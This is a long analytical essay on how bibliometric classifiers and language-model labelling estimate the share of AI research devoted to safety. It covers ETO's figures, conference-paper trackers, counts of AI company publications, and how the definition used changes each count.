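The date rules are a problem for studying change. ETO lists publication year among the clues it thought would help separate safety articles from others. The year is useful for sorting because safety research is mostly recent, but a classifier that rates recent articles as more likely to be about safety will show some growth whether or not it occurred. ETO's documentation groups the date rules with the keyword rules, so an outsider cannot tell how much the date rules matter.

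The safety classifier may also miss papers that use terms coined since its first version went into use in 2023. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) warn in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that keyword queries can become outdated, and most of the 83 rules work on a similar principle. ETO's log of major changes lists no newer version of the classifier.

The classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on articles held back for validation. Its precision is lower than the 80% to 88% that Aiken and colleagues report for CSET's classifiers of research on cybersecurity, language models and chips.

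The scores for safety depend on labels that people also disagreed about. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles and agreed with ETO's staff on 75%. ETO does not give Cohen's kappa, but it can be estimated from the scores ETO does report. Precision, recall and a score that averages the classifier's performance on safety and non-safety articles together imply that about 31% of the validation articles were about safety. If both groups marked 31% of the 256 articles as safety, they would agree on about 57% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.42.

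By the same arithmetic, the classifier matched the staff's labels on about 85% of the validation articles. It therefore seems to have reproduced ETO staff's judgment better than CSET colleagues did when they applied the same written definition. A better model would not help much, because the main uncertainty is over which articles count as AI safety.

### What a 2% share does to the errors

About 31% of the validation set was safety research, but the share in AI research as a whole is probably nearer 2%, so false positives make up a much larger share of what the classifier labels as safety there.

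Take 10,000 AI papers, of which 200, or 2%, are truly about safety. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly selects 1% of the other papers. It finds 180 of the 200 safety papers. It also selects 98 of the 9,800 others. The total is 278, so the measured share is 2.8%, and 98 of the 278 papers, about 35%, do not belong. In general, with a true share *s*, a recall *r* and a false-positive rate *f*, the measured share *m* is

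*m* = *rs* + *f*(1 − *s*).

Solving for the true share gives

*s* = (*m* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

ETO's published figures give *m* and *r* but not an *f* that applies to AI research as a whole. The validation scores imply that the classifier wrongly selected about 13% of the non-safety articles in that set. If that rate held across the corpus, the classifier would label at least 13% of AI research as safety, but it labels only 2% or 3%. The validation articles were evidently harder to sort than an average article on, say, tumour detection, as one would expect when many came from venues connected with safety.

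The false-positive rate for the whole corpus must therefore be small, but the estimate is sensitive to its exact value. The table assumes a measured share of 2% and ETO's recall of 79.8%.

| False positives among non-safety articles | True share of safety | Selected articles that belong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 75% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% | 25% |

If the validation precision of 73% carries over, the second row is nearly right and the published 2% is a fair estimate, but it may not carry over. An outsider could check, because ETO's public dataset, the Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex, gives the classifier's label for each work in the open bibliographic database OpenAlex. Reading 300 randomly chosen articles with a positive label would give the precision to within about five percentage points and show how many of them contain the phrase "AI safety".

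### Three releases

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has published three rounds of results, each covering six calendar years. The first appeared in 2024 in *The state of global AI safety research*, the second in 2025, and the third in 2026 as an update to ETO's online dashboard, the Research Almanac. The table's totals for the third round are calculated from each country's article count and percentage share, which the Almanac gives on its safety page and its page on AI as a whole.

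| Years | Safety articles | Growth over the window | All AI articles | Safety share | American share of safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | about 1.2 million | 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | not given | about 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | not given | about 1.85 million | about 3% | 21% |

The published 2% for the first round seems low, since 30,000 out of 1.2 million is 2.5%. The 1.2 million total for AI research comes from ETO's companion article, *The state of global AI research*. Both totals are rounded, so the true ratio might be 2.3% or 2.4%, which would round to 2%.

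The 2% figure is an average over six years, during which safety's share of AI research nearly doubled. Between 2017 and 2022, safety articles grew by a factor of 4.15 and AI articles by a factor of 2.21. If both grew at steady rates and the average was 2.5%, the share rose from about 1.7% in 2017 to about 3.2% in 2022. Quoting 2% as the current share therefore understates it, at least by ETO's definition.

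The fall in the American share needs a different explanation. Part of it could be real, because the number of safety articles grew by 66% in the United States between 2019 and 2024, compared with 365% in China and 1,481% in India. But faster growth elsewhere cannot explain why the number of American articles also fell, from about 13,500 for 2018–2023 (30% of 45,000) to the 11,829 the Almanac now gives for 2019–2024. The later period replaces 2018 with 2024, a much bigger year, so the American total should have risen, and the underlying data must have changed.

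In December 2024, Aiken and colleagues listed six databases behind the corpus, including the commercial Web of Science. The current documentation lists five, without Web of Science. In August 2025, ETO also replaced or revised the program that matches the affiliations on a paper to known organisations. In its announcement of the 2026 update, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, ETO describes the new affiliation data as more accurate.

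Missing affiliations lower every country's share but don't change the number of safety articles. According to ETO's documentation for the Almanac, an article counts for a country if at least one author gives an organisation there. An article without a usable affiliation stays in the total but may count for no country.

Many affiliations are probably missing. The ten leading countries account for at most 57% of safety articles in the latest data, compared with 69% of all AI articles. The rest have authors only in other countries or have no recorded country. Safety researchers may rely more on preprints, whose records often lack affiliations. That would explain why the American share fell much further for safety articles than for all AI articles, where it fell from 18% to 14%.

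OpenAlex, one of the five remaining sources, may have added to the problem. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined more than 13 million journal articles. In a September 2025 copy of the database, 95% of the articles from 2023 had a recorded institution, but only 61% of those from 2025 did. A new version released that November had also lost affiliations for many older articles. Jahn did not study ETO's corpus, so this is only a possible cause of the lower American count.

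The drop from 30% to 21% is therefore poor evidence that Americans have turned away from safety research. The changes in sources also make it risky to compare total counts from different releases. The rise from 2.5% to 3% fits the trend within the first window, but a different mix of databases could account for some of it.

### The career of the 2% figure

ETO gave its first results to Semafor before publishing them. Semafor reported that safety accounted for only 2% of AI research, and explained further down that the researchers had chosen the broader definition and "not just existential risks". It also noted that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is an advocate of AI safety. Choosing a broad definition makes safety's share larger, which does not fit a suspicion that CSET wanted safety to look neglected.

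DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) changed the 2% figure to "less than 2%" in a summary line, although ETO's totals point to slightly more than 2%. ETO's companion article on AI research in general repeated the 2% figure twice without explaining what counted as safety. ETO was more careful in its 2025 release, where it called its definition "very broad" and warned that the model sometimes produces false positives.

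The most prominent use is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), published in its final form in *Science* in May 2024. They write that "only an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety" and give no definition. They cite the CSET cluster study and the Almanac's page on AI safety, which they consulted in February 2024. The cluster study's estimate is less than 1%, which is below their range, and ETO's published estimate was 2%. The range looks like a rounded margin around ETO's figure, which would be a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but they do not explain it. One of them, Acharya, also co-wrote the cluster study.

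The omitted definition matters because the paper is about extreme risks, including an irreversible loss of human control, and a reader could easily conclude that 1% to 3% of AI papers address those risks. But Bengio and colleagues also use "safety" broadly. The research they call for includes robustness, interpretability and ways to reduce bias, all of which ETO counts. They argue that safety gets too little attention, and a narrower definition would probably have given a smaller number, so the omission does not exaggerate their case. The figure is harder to compare with their proposal that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, because it measures the share of papers rather than of spending.

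According to Semafor, people who think the risks are overblown argue that the same count, 30,000 safety papers, is significant for such a young technology. The broad definition favours this argument, since much of the total has little to do with catastrophe. When ETO picked out prominent clusters of safety research in 2024, it named their themes as data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

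## Counts made by language models

ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles and wrote 83 rules before they could train their classifier. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can sort papers without labelled examples. Researchers write a definition of AI safety, and a program sends it to the model with the title and abstract of one paper at a time. Two groups have counted safety research at leading AI conferences this way, and others have tried the method on AI companies' publications.

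### From a definition to a label

The model receives a text called a prompt, which typically lists the categories, defines each one, gives rules for borderline papers and specifies the form of the answer. The answer might consist of a category, a confidence level and a sentence of justification. The program stores the answers and counts the labels for each year.

A classifier like ETO's learns from labelled articles what its makers count as safety. With a language model, researchers can use a written definition instead, because the model has already learned terms such as "reward hacking" and "credit scoring" in its general training. Anyone who wants a different definition can edit a paragraph and run the count again. The model can also use context that a keyword search ignores. For example, Silva and Oduro point out that "alignment" can mean lining up two images or giving a system human values.

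It is hard to say how accurate such labels are. Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), in *AI on AI*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 could recognise AI research. They tried nine prompts, which varied the model's role (reader, researcher or expert) and the amount of guidance on doubtful cases. Both models reached 94% accuracy, measured against the subject categories that authors had chosen for their own preprints. Nobody has a comparable set of author-chosen labels for AI safety. A classifier can also be accurate overall and still miss many relevant papers. Another classifier in the same study was right 93% of the time but found only 60% of the AI papers, which was possible because most papers in the test were about something else.

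The choice of model and prompt wording matters too. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) covers 37 labelling tasks and estimates how often a model's labels would lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. The rate was 31% for the best models with 70 billion parameters and 50% for models with one billion. It exceeded 50% even on some tasks where the labels were very accurate. The paper recommends that researchers document every combination of model and prompt they try, including the ones they discard.

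### Every paper at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes the AI Safety Research Tracker, which covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, put each paper into one of four classes. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper.

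| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The missing conference probably does not distort the last row much, because the three have similar shares of safety papers.

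The Tracker reports a roughly 25-fold rise, from 0.3% to 8.3%. That multiple depends heavily on the nine papers counted for 2019. If the model missed three papers that year, the starting share would be 0.44% and the rise 19-fold. The fourfold rise between 2023 and 2025 is much more reliable because it starts from 101 papers.

The makers have published their prompt and the model's reasoning for every paper, so outsiders can check individual labels. But they report no precision, recall or kappa, and they revised the prompt until they thought the classification was fair by their own criteria. They wanted to score how relevant each paper was to the risk of human extinction, but gave up because language models judged this poorly and people disagreed. So although the Tracker's definition is narrow, it doesn't isolate the catastrophic sense of "AI safety", and some of its 2,328 safety papers are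 on narrow topics only vaguely connected to catastrophe.

Conference proceedings also omit workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The Tracker's makers therefore present it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. A citation search can find some of the omitted work. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader started with about 350 papers that Anthropic's model Claude had helped to find, then collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude read the ones it had confidently classified as safety papers, producing a database of close to 4,000. Without a matching count of all AI papers, the database cannot show whether safety's share has grown. It also favours work connected to the original 350 papers and has sparse coverage of 2020 and 2021. It missed two reports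 by Anthropic's interpretability researchers because the preprint versions had hardly any citations.

### Ten conferences and two stages

Silva and Oduro covered 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. They included the Tracker's three conferences, the general AI conference AAAI, three conferences on language processing, and three on ethics and society. They left out workshops and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Leaving out those tracks probably lowers the count of safety papers, since many safety papers introduce a new test for models.

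They asked whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, and they argue that it does not. They deliberately chose a narrow definition of safety because companies' safety frameworks use a similar one to decide which risks require action.

In the first stage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash classed each paper as ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It kept 8,374 papers, 5,202 on ethics and 3,172 on safety. In the second stage, another version of the same model received a prompt of about 4,100 words and judged whether safety or ethics was a side note, one of several equal goals or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which it was a side note, leaving 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety, which they call confirmed. Using the long prompt only on papers kept in the first stage cut the cost by about 81%.

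To save that money, Silva and Oduro classified each paper by the quick first reading alone. In the second stage, the model could record that a paper belonged in another class, but they did not act on those records. A safety paper that the first stage had classified as reliability never got a second reading. They also ran both stages at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, so a second run could label some borderline papers differently. Toney-Wails and colleagues set it to 0.

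| Year | All papers | Confirmed safety papers | Share | Tracker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 6.1% |

(Both shares for 2021–2022 are calculated from totals.)

Over the same period, ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213, or 6.0% of the total in 2025. Safety overtook it that year by only 69 papers, so reclassifying 35 papers from safety to ethics would reverse the order. Safety's lead is much more secure at the seven conferences on machine learning and language, where it had 1,255 papers to 836.

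Some of the growth in safety research comes from how Silva and Oduro define it. They class research on resisting malicious inputs as reliability when it concerns narrow image models, but as safety when it concerns language models. Someone who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and attacks on chatbots in 2025 would be counted as a safety researcher only in the later year, even though their subject had changed little.

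AI research as a whole has also shifted toward generative AI, which grew from about 15% of papers at leading conferences in 2022 to about 50% in 2025, according to *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026). Over the same period, the Tracker's safety share grew sixfold, from 1.0% to 6.1%. *Brainrot* uses a looser keyword search and puts safety at about 12% of papers in 2025. If all the safety papers counted by the Tracker were about generative AI, safety would have only doubled as a share of generative AI research, from about 6% to about 12%. More safety papers were about other kinds of model in 2022, so the real increase within generative AI was probably larger. Even so, a good part of the sixfold rise reflects the growth of generative AI in general.

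### Checking the labels

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by repeating both stages on samples of papers with Google's Gemma 4. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage (Cohen's kappa 0.89) and 95% of the time on which of the four classes it belonged to (kappa 0.85).

Agreement was lower in the second stage, which judged whether safety or ethics was a real goal of the paper. Kappa was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.61. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that falls less when most papers get the same label, was 0.79.

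A human reader then read the title and abstract of each paper on which the models disagreed. The reader sided with DeepSeek in 12 of 30 cases from the first stage and 29 of 34 from the second. DeepSeek's 18 first-stage errors were all papers it should have dropped, such as studies of bias in the statistical sense, and they resulted from the instruction to keep doubtful papers. DeepSeek did worse on disputed papers in the first stage even though that stage had the higher kappa.

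They acknowledge that their review did not cover papers that both models got wrong, and shared mistakes may be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. Sorting abstracts is a different task from answering exam questions, but the result is a reason not to treat a kappa of 0.89 as a measure of correctness.

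Silva and Oduro also argue that the rise in safety research does not depend on how they set the screen, because in every year safety's share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher before confirmation than after it. The rise is about six percentage points either way, but the growth rate differs. The share after confirmation rose thirteenfold, from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the share before confirmation must have risen only fourfold, from about 2% to about 8%. The thirteenfold increase therefore depends on the confirmation step, where the two models agreed least.

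### One scheme behind two counts

The shares in the Tracker and in Silva and Oduro's study never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. The two counts have a lot in common, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|
| AI safety (frontier & misalignment) | AI Safety: Frontier & Misalignment |
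| Truthfulness, reliability & XAI | Truthfulness, Reliability & eXplainable AI (XAI) |
| Ethics & fairness | AI Ethics & Fairness |
| General capabilities | General ML & Other |

Silva and Oduro's 19 subfields include all 17 of the Tracker's. The other two are evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, and third-party audits.

The two schemes probably have a common origin, but neither document shows whether one team borrowed from the other or both drew on another source. Two teams could easily arrive at "interpretability" and "scalable oversight" separately, because these are standard names. They are much less likely to have separately chosen "frontier & misalignment" as the label for safety, or a class that joins truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI. Silva and Oduro write that they adapted their safety subfields from published research agendas, including one by Anthropic, and their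 reference list does not include the Tracker. The Tracker's makers have published their prompts, but their post names no source for the categories.

The papers also overlap. About 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers come from the Tracker's three conferences, and the two projects have the same number of papers from those conferences in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Both projects also used DeepSeek models, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make more similar errors. The match between the counts is good evidence that the procedure gives stable results when repeated, but weak evidence that the labels are right, because a mistake in the shared definition or an error common to DeepSeek's models would affect both counts in the same way.

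Silva and Oduro's human reader looked only at disputed papers. A stronger test would have people label a random sample of papers without seeing any model's answers.

### What AI companies publish

Conference proceedings contain only part of what the large AI companies write about safety, so some researchers have counted the companies' output directly.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, worked mostly by hand. They searched company websites and a preprint server for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found 80 relevant to building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They used a language model only to check how they had sorted the papers by topic. Their list leaves out unpublished research and anything the companies published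 in other formats. They did not count the companies' other papers, so their data cannot be used to calculate what share of all the companies' papers these 80 make up.

Even a careful list of this kind has unclear limits. The largest group, with 31 papers, covers better ways to train models with human feedback. Delaney and colleagues note that this technique began as a safety measure and also makes chatbots more helpful, and that there is no clear line between safety and capabilities research.

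Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much broader definition in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a study from the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council in the US. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Searching titles and abstracts for 23 words and phrases, some as common as "control" and "evaluation", removed about half the papers. A small OpenAI model rejected about two thirds of the rest. The remaining 1,178 papers, 12.5% of the total, deal with making AI safer or more reliable before or after release.

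Strauss and colleagues report that safety and reliability make up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', after dividing credit for each paper among its authors. The exact figures are uncertain because the study gives two totals for the companies' papers on generative AI, and the companies' 255 safety papers are 17% of one and 20% of the other. The companies' share is higher than the universities' either way. The study also names three OpenAI models in describing how it sorted the papers, which makes it hard to repeat.

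Strauss and colleagues mainly complain that companies concentrate on testing and aligning models before release and neglect the harm that products do in use. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint about dilution. They attribute the focus partly to commercial reasons and partly to ideas about existential risk. Only 4% of company papers, against 6% of university papers, touch on areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Those percentages are probably too low, because they come from short lists of keywords. A medical paper counts only if it mentions hospitals, health insurance or clinicians, so one about diagnosing patients could be missed. The researchers also found just four papers in their collection on moderation and filtering, so if content filtering has taken over the phrase "AI safety", it did not happen through research published by these companies and universities.

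Their collection leaves out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's risks and test results. They did not search Meta's website, and they rely on OpenAlex for most of the other companies' papers. They use citations to measure each organisation's influence, but they noticed that an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, appeared only as an earlier version with none.

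*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare companies. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave only the titles to Gemini Flash 3, a Google model, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a title as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve for each company.

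The safety share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke was surprised by the fall and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from 2023. The evidence is too thin to support this conclusion, because OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year and Finke acknowledges that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. The comparison also mixes blog posts with papers. A company may put a post on its front page to attract customers, whereas DeepMind's index lists research of every kind.

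Readers of the cross-posted version of Finke's analysis identified two more problems. The count understates Anthropic's safety work because it leaves out the company's separate alignment blog, where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. DeepMind publishes a great deal of scientific research that has nothing to do with chatbots, which lowers its safety share regardless of how it treats safety. Finke agreed to add the alignment blog to a later version.

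One reader also doubted that public documents could answer the question, because the leading companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects a year, and publishes 15 of each. Safety makes up half of its published research but only a fifth of its work. The next year it does the same work but publishes 35 of the capabilities projects, perhaps because it has more products to advertise. The safety share of its publications falls from 50% to 30%. Finke suggests that something similar may explain Anthropic's decline, since the people who build products such as its coding assistant have become more vocal.

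## How the definition changes the count

The AI Safety Research Tracker and Silva and Oduro's study produce nearly the same numbers, partly because they sort papers into nearly the same categories. Measuring how much the definition matters requires applying different definitions to the same papers. Silva and Oduro did this with labels from an earlier study of whether safety researchers and ethics researchers work together.

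### Keywords first, a language model second

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conference venues. Four of the venues cover AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. From surveys of the two fields, they compiled 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the main contribution of each paper that matched at least one keyword was to safety or ethics. Of the 11,831 papers that matched, the model kept 6,442.

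They added the model because the keywords did badly on their own. In a test on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated ones, the safety keywords found 90.67% of the safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41.3%. The ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers, with a false-positive rate of 56%. The success rates would probably be lower for papers in general, because the safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords.

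The 41.3% false positive rate cannot describe the whole collection. If the safety keywords had wrongly matched that share of all unrelated papers, about 40,000 papers would have reached the model instead of 11,831. Roytburg and Miller may have counted ethics papers that contained a safety keyword as false positives, in which case the rate would mainly reflect the vocabulary that the two fields share.

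Two people labelled 120 papers to check the model's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two labellers, based on 111 examples. But 111/120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure appears to be the share of papers they agreed on, with no correction for chance. Two people who keep about the same number of papers and reject the rest would agree by chance at least half the time. The real kappa was therefore probably 0.85 or lower, which is still good for this kind of judgment. The model agreed with one labeller on 109 of the 120 papers and with the other on 113.

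Roytburg and Miller used the model only to decide which papers to keep. They then labeled each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the number of all keywords it matched. A score of 1 made it a "pure" safety paper (2,874 papers), a score of 0 a pure ethics paper (2,959), and anything in between a mixed one (609). Suppose a paper studies whether rejected loan applicants understand the reasons that a bank's software gives them. It counts as pure safety if its only match is "explainability", which is on the safety list, but as pure ethics if its only match is "transparency", which is on the ethics list.

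### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller then linked people who had written papers together, leaving out the 78% of authors with only one paper in the collection. They found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same field. They take this as evidence of a split between safety and ethics that is more social and institutional than intellectual.

The 83.1% figure does not establish Roytburg and Miller's claim that four out of five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one field. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% are mixed, meaning that their papers matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. These two percentages give exactly 83.1% overall if no links involve mixed authors. So the calculation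 seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one side.

About half the links would fall within one field by chance, since the two sides are of similar size. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random and confirmed that 83.1% is well above chance. But shuffling doesn't correct for the fact that authors get their labels from their papers, so each joint paper makes its authors more likely to get the same label. Two people whose only papers are joint ones will always count as being in the same field.

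Other results point to a weaker divide. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected this closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Roytburg and Miller also acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't measure whether people read and cite the other side's work.

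### The same papers under two schemes

Silva and Oduro searched their own collection by title for the papers that Roytburg and Miller studied. They found 4,317 (79.3%) of the 5,446 papers from venues that both studies cover. In the data, these papers fall into three groups, with explainability separate from the rest of safety.

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability and explanation | General machine learning |
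|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The four columns on the right show how Silva and Oduro classified the papers. They kept the ethics label for four out of five ethics papers, but the safety label for only about one in four safety papers. More of the safety papers went to each of their two classes unrelated to safety or ethics.

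One change to the scheme would more than double the overlap. In numbers of papers, 27.3% of the 1,882 is about 514 and 31.0% is about 583. Anyone who thinks that reliability belongs to safety can add the two:

(514 + 583) / 1,882 = 1,097 / 1,882 = 58.3%.

Both calculations use the same papers and the same model judgments, and differ only in how they define the category. Silva and Oduro suggest this addition to readers who prefer a broader definition. It applies only to the matched papers, so safety's share of all conference papers would not necessarily double. That share depends on how many reliability papers the whole collection contains.

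Even with reliability included, 41.7% of the papers fall outside the definition. Silva and Oduro explain the general machine learning group as papers that use safety vocabulary in another sense, such as those on conservative reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to be cautious about actions it has little data on. One of the two models may instead have misclassified some of these papers, but nobody has read a sample to check.

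This comparison uses the labels from Silva and Oduro's first stage. Their second stage confirmed only 68.8% of the papers that the first stage labeled as safety. If it confirmed the same fraction of the matched papers, only about 19% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety would be confirmed.

The two studies disagree mostly about whether a paper belongs to safety or to ordinary machine learning, and rarely about whether it belongs to safety or ethics. Excluding the explainability group, about 2,490 of the matched papers are classed as either safety or ethics under both schemes, and 89% of those are in the same class under both. Public complaints about dilution are mostly about bias and lending, which lie on the border between safety and ethics, but the decision about robustness changes the total much more in counts of conference papers.

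### Why the boundary of ethics hardly moves

The two definitions of ethics are almost the same. Roytburg and Miller's prompt lists bias, fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and governance. Silva and Oduro's definition covers harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. The two definitions of safety differ more. Roytburg and Miller ask whether advanced systems are "robust, reliable, and behave as intended", a description that fits almost any well-made system. Silva and Oduro count only work on highly capable systems, so they exclude a paper on making an ordinary system reliable.

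Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers were the proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety, so they started from the 383 papers in their earlier review and added 1,397 from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers, chosen from lists in previous surveys. They therefore had to decide for themselves what counted as safety, whereas conference organisers and reviewers had already decided what counted as ethics.

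Those conferences help explain why Silva and Oduro's results agree with Roytburg and Miller's. The two studies agree on 96.6% of the papers from FAccT and 95.3% of those from AIES, but on only 37.3% of the papers from the general conference NeurIPS. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller kept. A test limited to general conferences would probably show a less stable boundary for ethics. Roytburg and Miller's keyword test also found that ethics was harder to identify by its vocabulary than safety, so the boundary appears stable only when a model classifies papers by the subject of their abstracts.

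Safety, by contrast, covers such a wide range of problems that people can reasonably draw its boundary in many different places. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, list robustness to unfamiliar conditions, safe exploration and threats to human existence as concerns of the same field. They suggest that the severity of the worst risks has helped make "AI safety" prominent and broad in international discussions.

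The scope can also shrink. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage along with cyberattacks and loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) dropped the first four subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations panel. The new edition still covers much more than catastrophe, but the official use of "AI safety" became narrower between the two editions.

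### Four definitions and six contested topics

The table compares the 2026 edition of the international report with the three definitions used to count papers. The report classifies risks, not papers, so its column shows what a count based on its scope would include.

| Topic | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of image classifiers | yes | yes, if a keyword matches | no, reliability | no, because it covers only general-purpose AI |
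| Explainability | yes | yes | split between safety, reliability and ethics | only for general-purpose AI |
| Social bias in language models | yes | no, ethics | usually ethics | no, but the 2025 edition covered bias |
| Privacy | mostly no | no, ethics | mostly ethics | no, but the 2025 edition covered it |
| Research agendas | ordinarily no | no rule | no rule | does not apply |
| Policy papers | less likely | usually ethics | safety if they concern highly capable systems | covers risk management but recommends no policies |

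Silva and Oduro classify explainability research by its purpose. Work that reveals how models reason or represent things counts as safety, even if it uses toy models. Methods for explaining the output of a narrow system count as reliability, and explanations for people affected by a decision count as ethics. They make an exception for papers on social bias that treat it mainly as a problem of frontier models, for example in tests of harmlessness. For privacy, the exception is attacks that extract training data from large language models, which they class as safety.

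Calling one definition broad and another narrow is a simplification. Silva and Oduro's definition is the narrowest of the three used to count papers, but it includes a policy paper about preventing loss of control, which ETO would probably leave out.

### Three hard cases

Two careful readers could apply ETO's rules and disagree about whether to count *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. ETO excludes research agendas, which might rule the paper out. But the paper's subjects, such as faulty objectives and unfamiliar conditions, are on ETO's list of included topics. The paper also reviews earlier work, and ETO counts review papers as research.

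"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) has two of Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords in its abstract, "reward hacking" and "distributional shift", and their prompt would probably accept it. They credit the paper with turning philosophical worries about superintelligence into a technical programme, but they could not count it because their collection starts in 2020. Under Silva and Oduro's definition it is a borderline case, because its running example is an office-cleaning robot and it warns that a focus on extreme scenarios can lead to needless speculation. Their model would probably still label it safety, because the instructions favour keeping doubtful papers. A robot built only to clean offices would fall outside the scope of the 2026 international report.

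The second case is a hypothetical paper on a robot arm that learns a task without trying movements that could injure someone. This is "safe exploration", one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. ETO would probably count the paper because the paper aims to prevent harmful side effects. Roytburg and Miller could miss it because "safe exploration" is not among their keywords. Silva and Oduro's scheme would probably classify it as reliability or general machine learning. A count made ten years later can therefore leave out a problem that helped to define AI safety in 2016.

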